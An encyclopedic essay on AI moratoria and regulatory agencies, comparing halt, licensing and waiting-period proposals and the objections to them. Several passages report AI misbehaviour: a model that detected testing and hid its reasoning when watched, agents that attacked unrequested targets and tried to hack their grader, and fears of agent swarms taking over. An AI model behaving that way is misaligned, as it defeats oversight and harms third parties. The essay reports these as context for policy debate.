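# Effects of AI Moratoria and Regulatory Agencies on State Power and Innovation

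## What is proposed and what critics fear

An AI moratorium is a temporary legal ban on some kind of work on artificial intelligence, lasting either for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. An AI agency is a public body with legal power to set rules for AI developers, inspect them, and approve or stop their work. Campaigners, legislators and some employees of the leading AI companies want governments to adopt one or both because they doubt the companies can keep control of the systems they build. Critics reply that these measures would give governments too much power and stifle innovation.

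Most of the proposals concern frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combined a halt and a new agency in one US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval before deployment. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, roughly AI that exceeds human ability across most domains.

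### Halts, licences and lighter rules

A software company can ordinarily sell anything the law does not forbid, but under licensing it must first get approval from a public authority. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) classes the MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, as a full licensing regime because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Approval can also apply to the company instead of its product. Representative Pramila Jayapal has outlined federal charters for AI companies, modeled on those for national banks (*Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). A moratorium goes further than either approach because developers cannot get approval while it lasts.

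An AI agency and a licensing requirement are separate ideas, though people often conflate them. An agency may only collect reports, or it may hold an emergency power over work that otherwise needs no permission. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). An official must find a danger before using an emergency order to stop work, whereas a licence requires the developer to satisfy the official before starting and to wait while they resolve any disagreement.

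Disclosure duties are lighter because the developer must publish its safety plans or report accidents but does not need permission to proceed. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly impose duties of this kind. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these two state laws with a federal draft.

Liability applies later still, when a court makes someone pay after the damage. Some of this law already exists in England and Wales. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports a UK legal taskforce's view that businesses can owe compensation for AI harms they never intended, and in some cases, such as defective products, regardless of fault. Liability needs no inspectors or permits, which appeals to people who distrust agencies. But it only deters harms that a company would survive and could pay for, and the people who want a moratorium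 are worried about far larger ones.

Actual bills mix these tools. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, combines government testing inside companies, a power to block releases and liability rules.

### Training, compute and thresholds

Developers make a model by training it. A program feeds the model enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, until its outputs improve. Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model. The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

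A threshold is the level of compute, cost or capability above which a rule applies. The FRONTIER Act would set the threshold for a frontier model at more than 10^26 training operations, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations per second, would take about four months to reach that total. Other bills base the threshold on cost. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, would cover systems whose training used over $100 million of computing, with a further test based on revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

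Legislators like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate compute before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But compute is only a proxy for capability, so a better training method can produce a strong model that falls below the threshold. The authority must then either lower the threshold or allow the model.

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter them. An order to shut down one company's service does not affect copies on other people's machines. A licensing rule therefore has to apply to these models before they are released.

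### What "state power" and "innovation" cover

"State power" here means the power of government in general. It has three parts that can grow separately: legal authority (what a government may lawfully order), information (what it can find out), and discretion (officials' freedom to choose whom they act against).

An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 shows how easily the government can gain information about AI developers. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the order also set up classified benchmarks under the National Security Agency and a government-managed review window before release. Participation is voluntary, but an agency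 that tests a model before release still learns new things about its developer.

Broad definitions often give officials discretion. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary of the Sanders–Casar bill published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, defines superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Someone must decide how broad the range has to be and how easy the modification. Whether today's models qualify is already open to dispute, and two firms with similar systems could get different answers. A British bill of the same month instead defines the forbidden systems by their capacity to neutralise or circumvent human authorities. That is narrower in one way, since cognitive ability alone would not be enough, but an official would still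 have to judge a capacity that a system may never have shown.

"Innovation" also has several meanings. It can mean progress at the frontier, where a few very large developers build the most capable models; entry by new firms, most of which build smaller models or products based on other companies' models; or development in particular places, such as one country or a region far from the leading laboratories. A single rule can affect these differently. A threshold of 10^26 operations affects frontier developers but not most start-ups. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act promote this kind of narrow coverage, and the Office of Rep. Obernolte argues that tying coverage to large research spending spares smaller innovators needless red tape. Jayapal's charter requirement would affect much smaller firms, because even companies worth less than $1 billion would need a charter. If only one country halted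 development, frontier progress might continue elsewhere.

### The two objections

Critics' strongest argument about state power is that no government can enforce a halt or a licence without knowing who holds large amounts of compute and what they are doing with it, so it must first acquire the means to monitor them. It must then have the power to refuse permission to companies whose products answer questions, write text and run other firms' software, and it could use that power to extract favours from them. Agencies also seldom close once the emergency that justified them has passed. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports a cruder version of the worry from Trump, who told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

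This objection holds only if the agency would add to the power the government already has or would take anyway, and if the limits in the statute (a narrow scope, appeal to the courts, an expiry date) would fail to contain it. Showing that the agency would hold new powers isn't enough, since every regulator does. The first condition is uncertain. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as in effect formalising the Trump administration's current approach. If they are right, the realistic alternative to a licensing statute may be informal approval with fewer written limits, which a critic of state power might dislike more.

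Critics fear that requiring approval would hurt innovation. Approval takes time and money, and much of the expense is the same for small and large applicants, so a rule that is only a nuisance to a large company can put a new one out of business. Delay also harms people whom nobody counts, such as patients who would have had a drug sooner. And if other countries do not follow, the work moves abroad, along with the jobs and influence. Trump told the UN that he was "not going to stifle growth" of a technology he expects to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, in a speech quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

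A moratorium is meant to slow frontier research, so critics who object to the slowdown must also show that the lost research would have been worth more than the danger avoided, that the burden would spread to firms and uses the rule was not meant to cover, or that the dangerous work would continue elsewhere and leave nobody safer. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he speaks warmly of the medical breakthroughs AI could bring. Whether a halt could be kept that narrow is an empirical question.

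The two objections are also hard to address together. If developers can escape a halt by moving abroad or splitting up their computing, the halt reduces innovation at home and adds little safety. The obvious remedy is closer monitoring and wider jurisdiction, which is exactly what critics fear in the first objection. Exempting small developers creates a similar problem, because officials must then enforce the limit on who is exempt.

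### From an open letter to draft laws

The public debate about a halt dates largely from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The laboratories did not stop, but legislators still cite the letter. A 2026 bill to halt data centre construction mentions it near the beginning, according to the forum post *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*.

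Governments tried milder measures first. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, but Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state board to oversee them, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. By June 2026, however, California, New York and Illinois all had frontier safety laws focused on disclosure, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

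Meanwhile, calls for a pause had become calls for a ban. In 2025 more than 800 prominent figures, including AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on superintelligence pending scientific consensus, according to a signer's commentary for the British defence institute RUSI. Industry insiders made a more limited request in July 2026, when over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act both reached the House on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached another company's systems.

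Bills proposing bans followed in September. On September 8, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the UK parliament. ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted it, says in *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* that its purposes are to prohibit such systems and establish "monitoring and control powers". Bills from individual members rarely become law in Britain, and Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government will not back this one, though it is exploring narrower measures. Sanders and Casar unveiled their own bill on September 23.

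Six days later, the White House instead signed an accord with the heads of the largest AI companies, under which the firms promise internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump, who also signed, called it "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The signatories have since agreed to hire the auditors by December 31, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026).

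In the November elections the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which makes federal legislation more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto. In early December a group called Irreplaceable began campaigning to halt all frontier development. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in Congress on what a final law should contain.

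As of December 5, 2026, California's disclosure law is in force, while New York's has been signed but takes effect on January 1, 2027. The June executive order is in force but relies on the companies' cooperation, and the accord is a promise. The moratorium, the federal licence, the emergency stop order and the British ban are proposals.

### The other "AI moratorium"

American newspapers also use "AI moratorium" to mean a halt to AI regulation rather than to AI research. In 2025 the House version of a large budget bill contained a clause, Section 43201(c), that would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models or automated decision systems. The Senate removed the clause on July 1 by 99 votes to 1 (Hung 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*).

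Supporters of such a freeze argue that it would help innovation. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, says inconsistent state rules fall hardest on small businesses and may drive some services out of some states. At the same event, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia answered that states are "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can copy, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The trade association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal budget about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about how much faster firms would adopt AI, so it is weak evidence that state rules cost close to that much.

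The freeze has a mixed effect on government power. It would take authority from fifty state governments without giving a federal regulator a role in their place, which is Hung's main complaint. Efforts to limit state AI laws continued after the Senate vote. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the main attempts to override them over the following year was a statute. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have barred some new state duties on developers, but its Democratic sponsor now wants stricter state laws to survive.

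## Why a halt to large-scale AI training is proposed and how it would work

The case for halting large-scale AI training rests on four claims: the harm could be permanent, safety research lags behind what the models can do, no company or country can stop alone without falling behind its rivals, and the public never agreed to the risk. Without these claims, a milder remedy would be enough. For example, if the worst harm were reversible, governments could wait for it to happen and then legislate, as they have with most technologies, and if companies could stop on their own, a law would be unnecessary.

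### The argument for stopping

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, presents the case for a halt and a draft treaty. Scher and colleagues concede that humanity could probably survive economic upheaval, AI-assisted terrorism or a war that AI helped to start. They doubt that it could survive a system capable enough to take control and keep it, because nobody could then correct the mistake. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance justifies stopping, because nuclear regulators impose strict rules against dangers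 hundreds of times less likely.

That figure comes from a poll of opinions about an event with no track record, so it can't be relied on the way an engineer's failure rate can. It does show that many specialists take the danger seriously. Most of the objections concern a separate question, whether a halt would reduce that danger.

The claim about safety research starts from how little developers understand of a model's inner workings. No one can reliably identify a model's goal from its billions of parameters or edit them to give it a better one. Companies still cannot stop users from coaxing forbidden outputs out of their models, which ought to be far easier than controlling a system smarter than its makers. Tests have also become harder to trust. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* reports that, about half the time, OpenAI's Astra model detected that researchers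 were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they could not say whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it.

Even some opponents of a halt, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agree that the gap between capability and safety is widening. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer because models now do more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He also points to the July breach by OpenAI's agents, which attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their performance. He worries that within a year a more capable swarm of agents, no better behaved, could take over the entire internet.

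*Who Can Say No?* (2026) explains that even companies that are worried don't stop because one that pauses while the rest continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and the world would be no safer. Investors add to the pressure. The paper cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

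AI companies do sometimes pause training. OpenAI halted its biggest training run for a few weeks in the autumn, and Anthropic says it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. But these are delays of weeks, and neither company gave up its position in the industry. Nothing suggests that either would pause for a year while its rivals continued.

Campaigners disagree about whether a company should stop even if others do not. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but objects to telling safety-minded companies and employees to quit regardless of what others do, because if no global deal is reached, the people most worried about safety will have left the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, replies in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that someone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason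 to continue. A legal halt would remove the dilemma by requiring everyone it covered to stop at the same time.

The argument from consent holds that a few companies should not decide, as they do now, how much risk of global catastrophe everyone bears. People cannot opt out of that risk the way a patient can refuse an experimental drug. 80,000 Hours reports that two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast, but this does not mean they would support a ban enforced with prison sentences. Nor have people consented to forgoing medical treatments that AI might help find. The argument therefore more clearly supports having legislatures decide the question than any particular decision.

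### What the halts would forbid

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* recounts a 2023 debate about pausing AI among forecasters, activists and people concerned with humanity's long-term future. All of them thought AI was dangerous, but they could not agree on what "pause" meant. The word still covers very different schemes. Comparing them requires knowing what each one forbids, whom it covers, how violations would be detected, what the penalty is and what would end the halt.

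*AI 2040: Plan A* and the "hardwired pause" are two more proposals for a halt, alongside the 2023 open letter, the Sanders–Casar bill and the MIRI draft. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a scenario it recommends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarizes the scenario as one in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause frontier development in 2035 when models match top human experts, and restart it in 2040. More than two dozen university researchers proposed the hardwired pause in October 2026, under which countries would stop making the chips on which companies train frontier models.

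| Proposal | What it forbids | Who is covered | How authorities find breaches | Penalty | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories | No method given | None | At least six months pass |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced AI development for now; superintelligence for good | Any person or entity subject to US law | A new federal department monitors frontier systems | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | For the pause, working federal rules and reviews; for the ban, nothing |
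| MIRI draft agreement | Training above 10^24 FLOP; research towards superintelligence | Ideally every country, led by the US and China | Chip tracking, monitoring, interviews, whistleblowers | Sanctions, visa bans, disruption of the project | Superintelligence can be built safely, possibly decades away |
| AI 2040: Plan A | Racing to superintelligence; from 2035, any frontier advance | The US and China first, then other countries with major programmes or chip industries | Declared compute, inspections, open research | The other side can resume | Restart in 2040 |
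| Hardwired pause | Making training-capable chips; training new frontier models | The US and China, preferably others | A chip census and control of the supply chain | Loss of the agreement and its future benefits | About ten years, depending on training efficiency |

The letter's signers defined their limit by reference to GPT-4, then the strongest public model. Scher and colleagues use compute instead. They would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unregulated. Their upper limit is a hundredth of the one in the FRONTIER Act. It is also below the compute used to train some models already in public use, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). People could keep using existing models, but nobody could lawfully train another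 on that scale.

The limit is so low partly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and partly because better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute each year. *AI breakout time* adds that stopping well short of a dangerous system gives other countries more time to detect cheating. Existing models speed up the development of new ones, so the last fifth of the way to such a system takes less time than the fifth before it. The drawback of a low limit is that it also applies to many developers who are far from the frontier.

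A ban on training does little once somebody has trained the dangerous system. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) therefore distinguishes restrictions on training, on inference (running a finished model) and on post-training (adjusting a model after its main training). A government that acted late would have to control how people run and modify models, which affects far more users. A government in a hurry might use a cruder stopgap, such as the one AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, which is to make companies devote all their compute to serving customers until rules for resuming training exist.

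The hardwired pause builds that division between training and use into the hardware. Training requires certain operations that a chip designer can restrict, leaving a chip that runs existing models efficiently but is impractical for making new ones. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote the proposal, told Nautilus that such chips could even be limited to running models that had passed safety standards. Countries would phase out the old chips as the new ones arrived. In a Mint article, Fithian, Holliday and a co-author suggest keeping some training-capable chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared research. They also admit that, with no new frontier models allowed, the companies that own the approved ones could become privileged monopolists unless regulators prevented it.

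Better algorithms can produce stronger models, as more chips can, and the proposals differ on how to control algorithmic research. The MIRI draft would make research towards superintelligence illegal. Plan A would also have governments slow algorithmic progress, but make the research public. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a critic argued that if researchers can publish freely, one of them will probably find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. A member of the project replied that restricting what researchers may tell each other would damage the public's ability to judge the risks. Both points seem right. Leaving research unrestricted could undermine the halt, but restricting it gives the state a power over speech that a limit on data centres does not.

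None of the schemes would switch off today's AI. In Plan A's scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. These figures are the scenario writers' guesses, but they illustrate how a proposal to delay superintelligence can still involve more technological change than most people would find comfortable.

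### Enforcing a halt and ending it

Advocates think inspectors could catch a large violation because frontier training is hard to hide. Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. A violator would have to commandeer that many chips while persuading inspectors that they were doing something else. The plan is weakest in the years before inference-only chips replace the old ones, when inspectors would need proof that ordinary chips were only running models. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists checks that might suffice, such as wiping the chips' memory every few minutes or accounting for more than 95% of their computation. Its author knew of no prototype that met those standards.

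Within one country, a halt can be enforced with criminal penalties. The Sanders–Casar bill provides for up to 20 years in prison, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. It also provides for a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. Courts cannot impose these penalties on another country, such as China. For enforcement between countries, Scher and colleagues list sanctions and visa bans, followed by disruption of a dangerous project if those fail. In Gan's analysis, the main deterrent is that the other country would find out and start training again.

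The proposals differ most in how the halt would end. The 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months, with no guarantee that this would be enough. The Sanders–Casar pause would end when the new department completes its rules, whether or not AI has been found safe. An energetic department might finish in a year, while a badly funded one could prolong the pause by doing nothing. The MIRI draft ties the end of its halt to a finding that AI is safe, so it sets no date, and it says the halt could last decades. Nobody fully controls when the hardwired pause would end, because more efficient training methods reduce the number of hidden chips needed to cheat.

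### Amodei's waiting period

On November 30, 2026, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with an outline for federal legislation. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026). His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that powerful AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that companies could not do so safely.

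Amodei rejects a general halt and proposes, among other things, a waiting period. After a company finishes a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, it could not use that model to improve future frontier models for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. The company could keep training other models in the meantime. The rule targets the loop in which each model speeds up development of the next, and it would give people some time to examine a new model before it helped design its successor. Amodei would also let the government block particular releases or training runs that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined administrative process.

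Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much the wait would slow AI progress. Under the generous assumption that the rule took effect in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement, the median delays would be about two months for the full automation of AI research and three and a half to five months for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. The distributions are very wide. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait as an experiment. By the same model, keeping to it throughout would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

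Lifland, who wants a pause, still calls the waiting period promising and would make it longer. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is more critical, comparing the plan to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 85. The comparison works only if nobody can detect the danger in advance, and Amodei's whole approach depends on testers being able to do so. Common Dreams reports that two AI Futures Project researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, say testers cannot, because nobody knows how to determine reliably what a model might later do. They say case-by-case approval could therefore become a stamp of approval that companies use to continue dangerously. The same article quotes Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI, who notes that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would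 have restricted the government's power to block models.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that the worry about authoritarian states is a reason against pausing alone, and that it disappears if those states pause too. He therefore asks whether Amodei would support a pause that bound everyone. If not, Amodei's case against a pause has to rest on his other two reasons, and advocates of a halt deny that companies can build superintelligence safely. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks the work needs many years. Much of the disagreement over whether to pace or pause depends on how long this work would take, and neither man can show that his estimate is right.

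### Whether a pause would backfire

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would make catastrophe more likely. She based this on the pause governments would probably adopt, which she expected to be easy to evade, limited to individual countries and badly timed. In her view, safety researchers would lose the chance to test their ideas on stronger models. Hardware would keep improving during the pause, so capability would jump when it ended. Some of the work would also move underground or to countries with looser rules, where the people doing it would care less about safety.

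Belrose argues that engineers seldom get anything complicated right the first time, so they have to build it, watch it fail and fix it. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had nothing resembling a general AI system to experiment on, and Belrose thinks that most of the theory they produced was useless or misleading. She expected a pause at the level of GPT-4 to put researchers back in that position. Amodei similarly argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them for signs of danger was like studying human psychology in bacteria.

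He now thinks the position has changed, and calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. This is a good but incomplete reply to Belrose's original argument. A halt today would leave researchers with far more to study than GPT-4, but by 2029 the models of 2026 may also seem too primitive to learn much from. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest safety problems to appear only in models so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. They and Belrose therefore agree that weaker models may not teach everything. Belrose concludes that researchers need to keep building in steps small enough to learn from, while Scher and colleagues conclude that nobody should take a step that allows only one attempt.

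Belrose assumed that the price-performance of chips doubles every two and a half years, so the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. Developers could use all of it on the day the pause ended. People call this a compute overhang, and the AI Futures Project has also warned about it.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a model in which the danger of an overhang depends on when the pause begins. The model adds up the monthly chances of catastrophe into a cumulative hazard. A 12-month pause at the start of the period in which AI takes over its own development adds only 0.028 to this total, because the paused AI system is still fairly weak and carries little risk. The pause then lowers the total by 0.201, because a laboratory that resumes with more compute gets through the later, riskier levels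 sooner. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the overall risk, because the paused system is by then dangerous in itself.

The early-pause result assumes that risk rises only in proportion to speed. If doubling the pace more than doubled the danger, a fast catch-up could make things worse, as Belrose fears. The model is still evidence against waiting until the last moment to pause. It also weighs somewhat against Plan A, which pauses only when AI systems match the best human experts, although Plan A reaches that level much more slowly than the laboratory in the model does.

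The hardwired pause addresses the overhang directly, since the chips that would cause the jump would not exist. Belrose had complained that most pause proposals left out hardware, and that is still true of the American bill, at least in its sponsors' summary. The bill is also the most vulnerable to her objection about work moving abroad, because it binds only people and companies that US law can reach. It directs the government to seek foreign agreements and use export controls, but does not make the pause conditional on either. Her criticism is therefore strong against a national pause on software alone and much weaker against the international designs, which are also much harder to achieve.

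### Whether a pause would ever end

Matthew Barnett, who took part in the same 2023 debate, worried that a pause could become indefinite. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* divides past moratoria into those that authorities soon lifted, such as the voluntary 1974 halt to some genetic engineering, and those that later became indefinite bans in law. Barnett puts the chance of a long, open-ended restriction on AI at between 10% and 50%, and thinks it would probably do more harm than good. However, Barnett regards a brief pause as much less bad and says that many other kinds of AI regulation may be desirable.

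A temporary halt could be hard to lift because officials would be blamed for any accident that followed, but not for medicines that went uninvented while the halt stayed in place. The question would also become political, with each party's voters committed to a side regardless of the state of the research. Barnett feared, as Belrose does, that a global ban would need a global enforcer, which might become a permanent tyranny. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates some pathways to authoritarian rule, but they think it creates fewer than the present course does.

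The estimate is a personal judgement with a fivefold range, so it is weak evidence. How far the worry applies depends on the conditions for ending a pause. It hardly applies to a six-month pause unless legislators renew it. It applies quite well to the Sanders–Casar pause, which could last as long as the department took to write its rules. Advocates of the bill's ban on superintelligence and of the MIRI draft would say that they intend an indefinite stop. People who put the chance of extinction at 10% or more will accept decades of delay to reduce it, while those who put it far lower will see the delay as decades of lost cures and growth.

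A fixed expiry date would meet Barnett's objection, but the halt could then end before the safety problem is solved. A compromise would be to let the halt lapse unless legislators vote to renew it, so that its defenders have to make their case again. The sponsors' summary of the bill mentions no such clause.

### Whether China would stop

Most critics eventually object that a rival would carry on. They argue that if the United States stopped and China did not, the world would get the same dangerous systems a little later, from a government that Americans trust less. Scher and colleagues largely accept this about a halt in one country. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause, and that a pact between the two countries alone would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

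Six months may be too low, because Chinese laboratories make part of their progress by learning from American ones and would have less to learn from if the Americans stopped. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models six to seven months behind and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. The estimate is based on compute. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months, and training on the outputs of American models (distillation) seems to recover about half of it. The evidence on distillation is scarce, and ChinaTalk adds its own allowance for other kinds of borrowing. It concludes that limits on American compute would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. This applies only to a slowdown, and a country that stopped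 completely would still eventually lose its lead.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built the same idea into a model of a pause. The country behind advances in two ways:

*follower's monthly progress = its own research + 0.106 × its distance behind the leader*

The last term represents ideas that spread from the leader. It shrinks as the gap closes, so a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. But Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project and fitted the model to match it, so the figure is an assumption and does not independently support ChinaTalk's estimate.

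The more original result concerns a pause that both countries join. Each would be better off if both stopped, but each could gain by secretly continuing. Each is deterred by the other's ability to detect cheating and respond in time. The time available to respond shrinks even if nobody cheats, because both countries keep accumulating chips, and a cheater with more chips can reach the frozen frontier faster. In Gan's example, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months two years later. Deterrence becomes too expensive once the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months, in month 18.9. The agreement holds until month 25.5 if both sides verifiably continue matching safety research, and until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, neither country has reason to join.

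Plan A requires a 60-month pause. On these numbers, the pause would fail well before then, though Gan describes them as illustrative and the payoffs to each country are assumed. The example has compute doubling every six months during the pause. An agreement to stop producing training-capable chips would slow that growth and so delay the failure considerably, which is perhaps the best argument for the hardwired design over one that monitors a growing number of data centres. The result also bears on Barnett's fear that a pause could last for ever, since a pause between rivals may be more likely to collapse early.

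All this assumes that the US and Chinese governments want to stop, and at the moment neither does. After Amodei's September essay, Trump refused to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Chinese suspicion began earlier. When Anthropic called in June for the major laboratories to slow or pause, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed days before to sell shares to the public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI advises the US government on AI risk, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty is a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects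 the two leaders to deal directly with each other, but only after an AI accident kills a great many people. He also says the technology for checking China's compliance does not yet exist.

Advocates answer the rivalry objection with a Cold War precedent. Sanders wrote in the Los Angeles Times that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and in 1987 the two countries agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. The precedent shows that enemies can verify a limit on weapons, but it is weaker evidence that they would give up a technology that also promises enormous civilian profits. The two sides have also not behaved quite as the rivalry objection predicts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, even allowing Nvidia's powerful H200 chips into China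 under certain conditions, which is hard to square with a belief that it is in a race it must win. The White House and Beijing also agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

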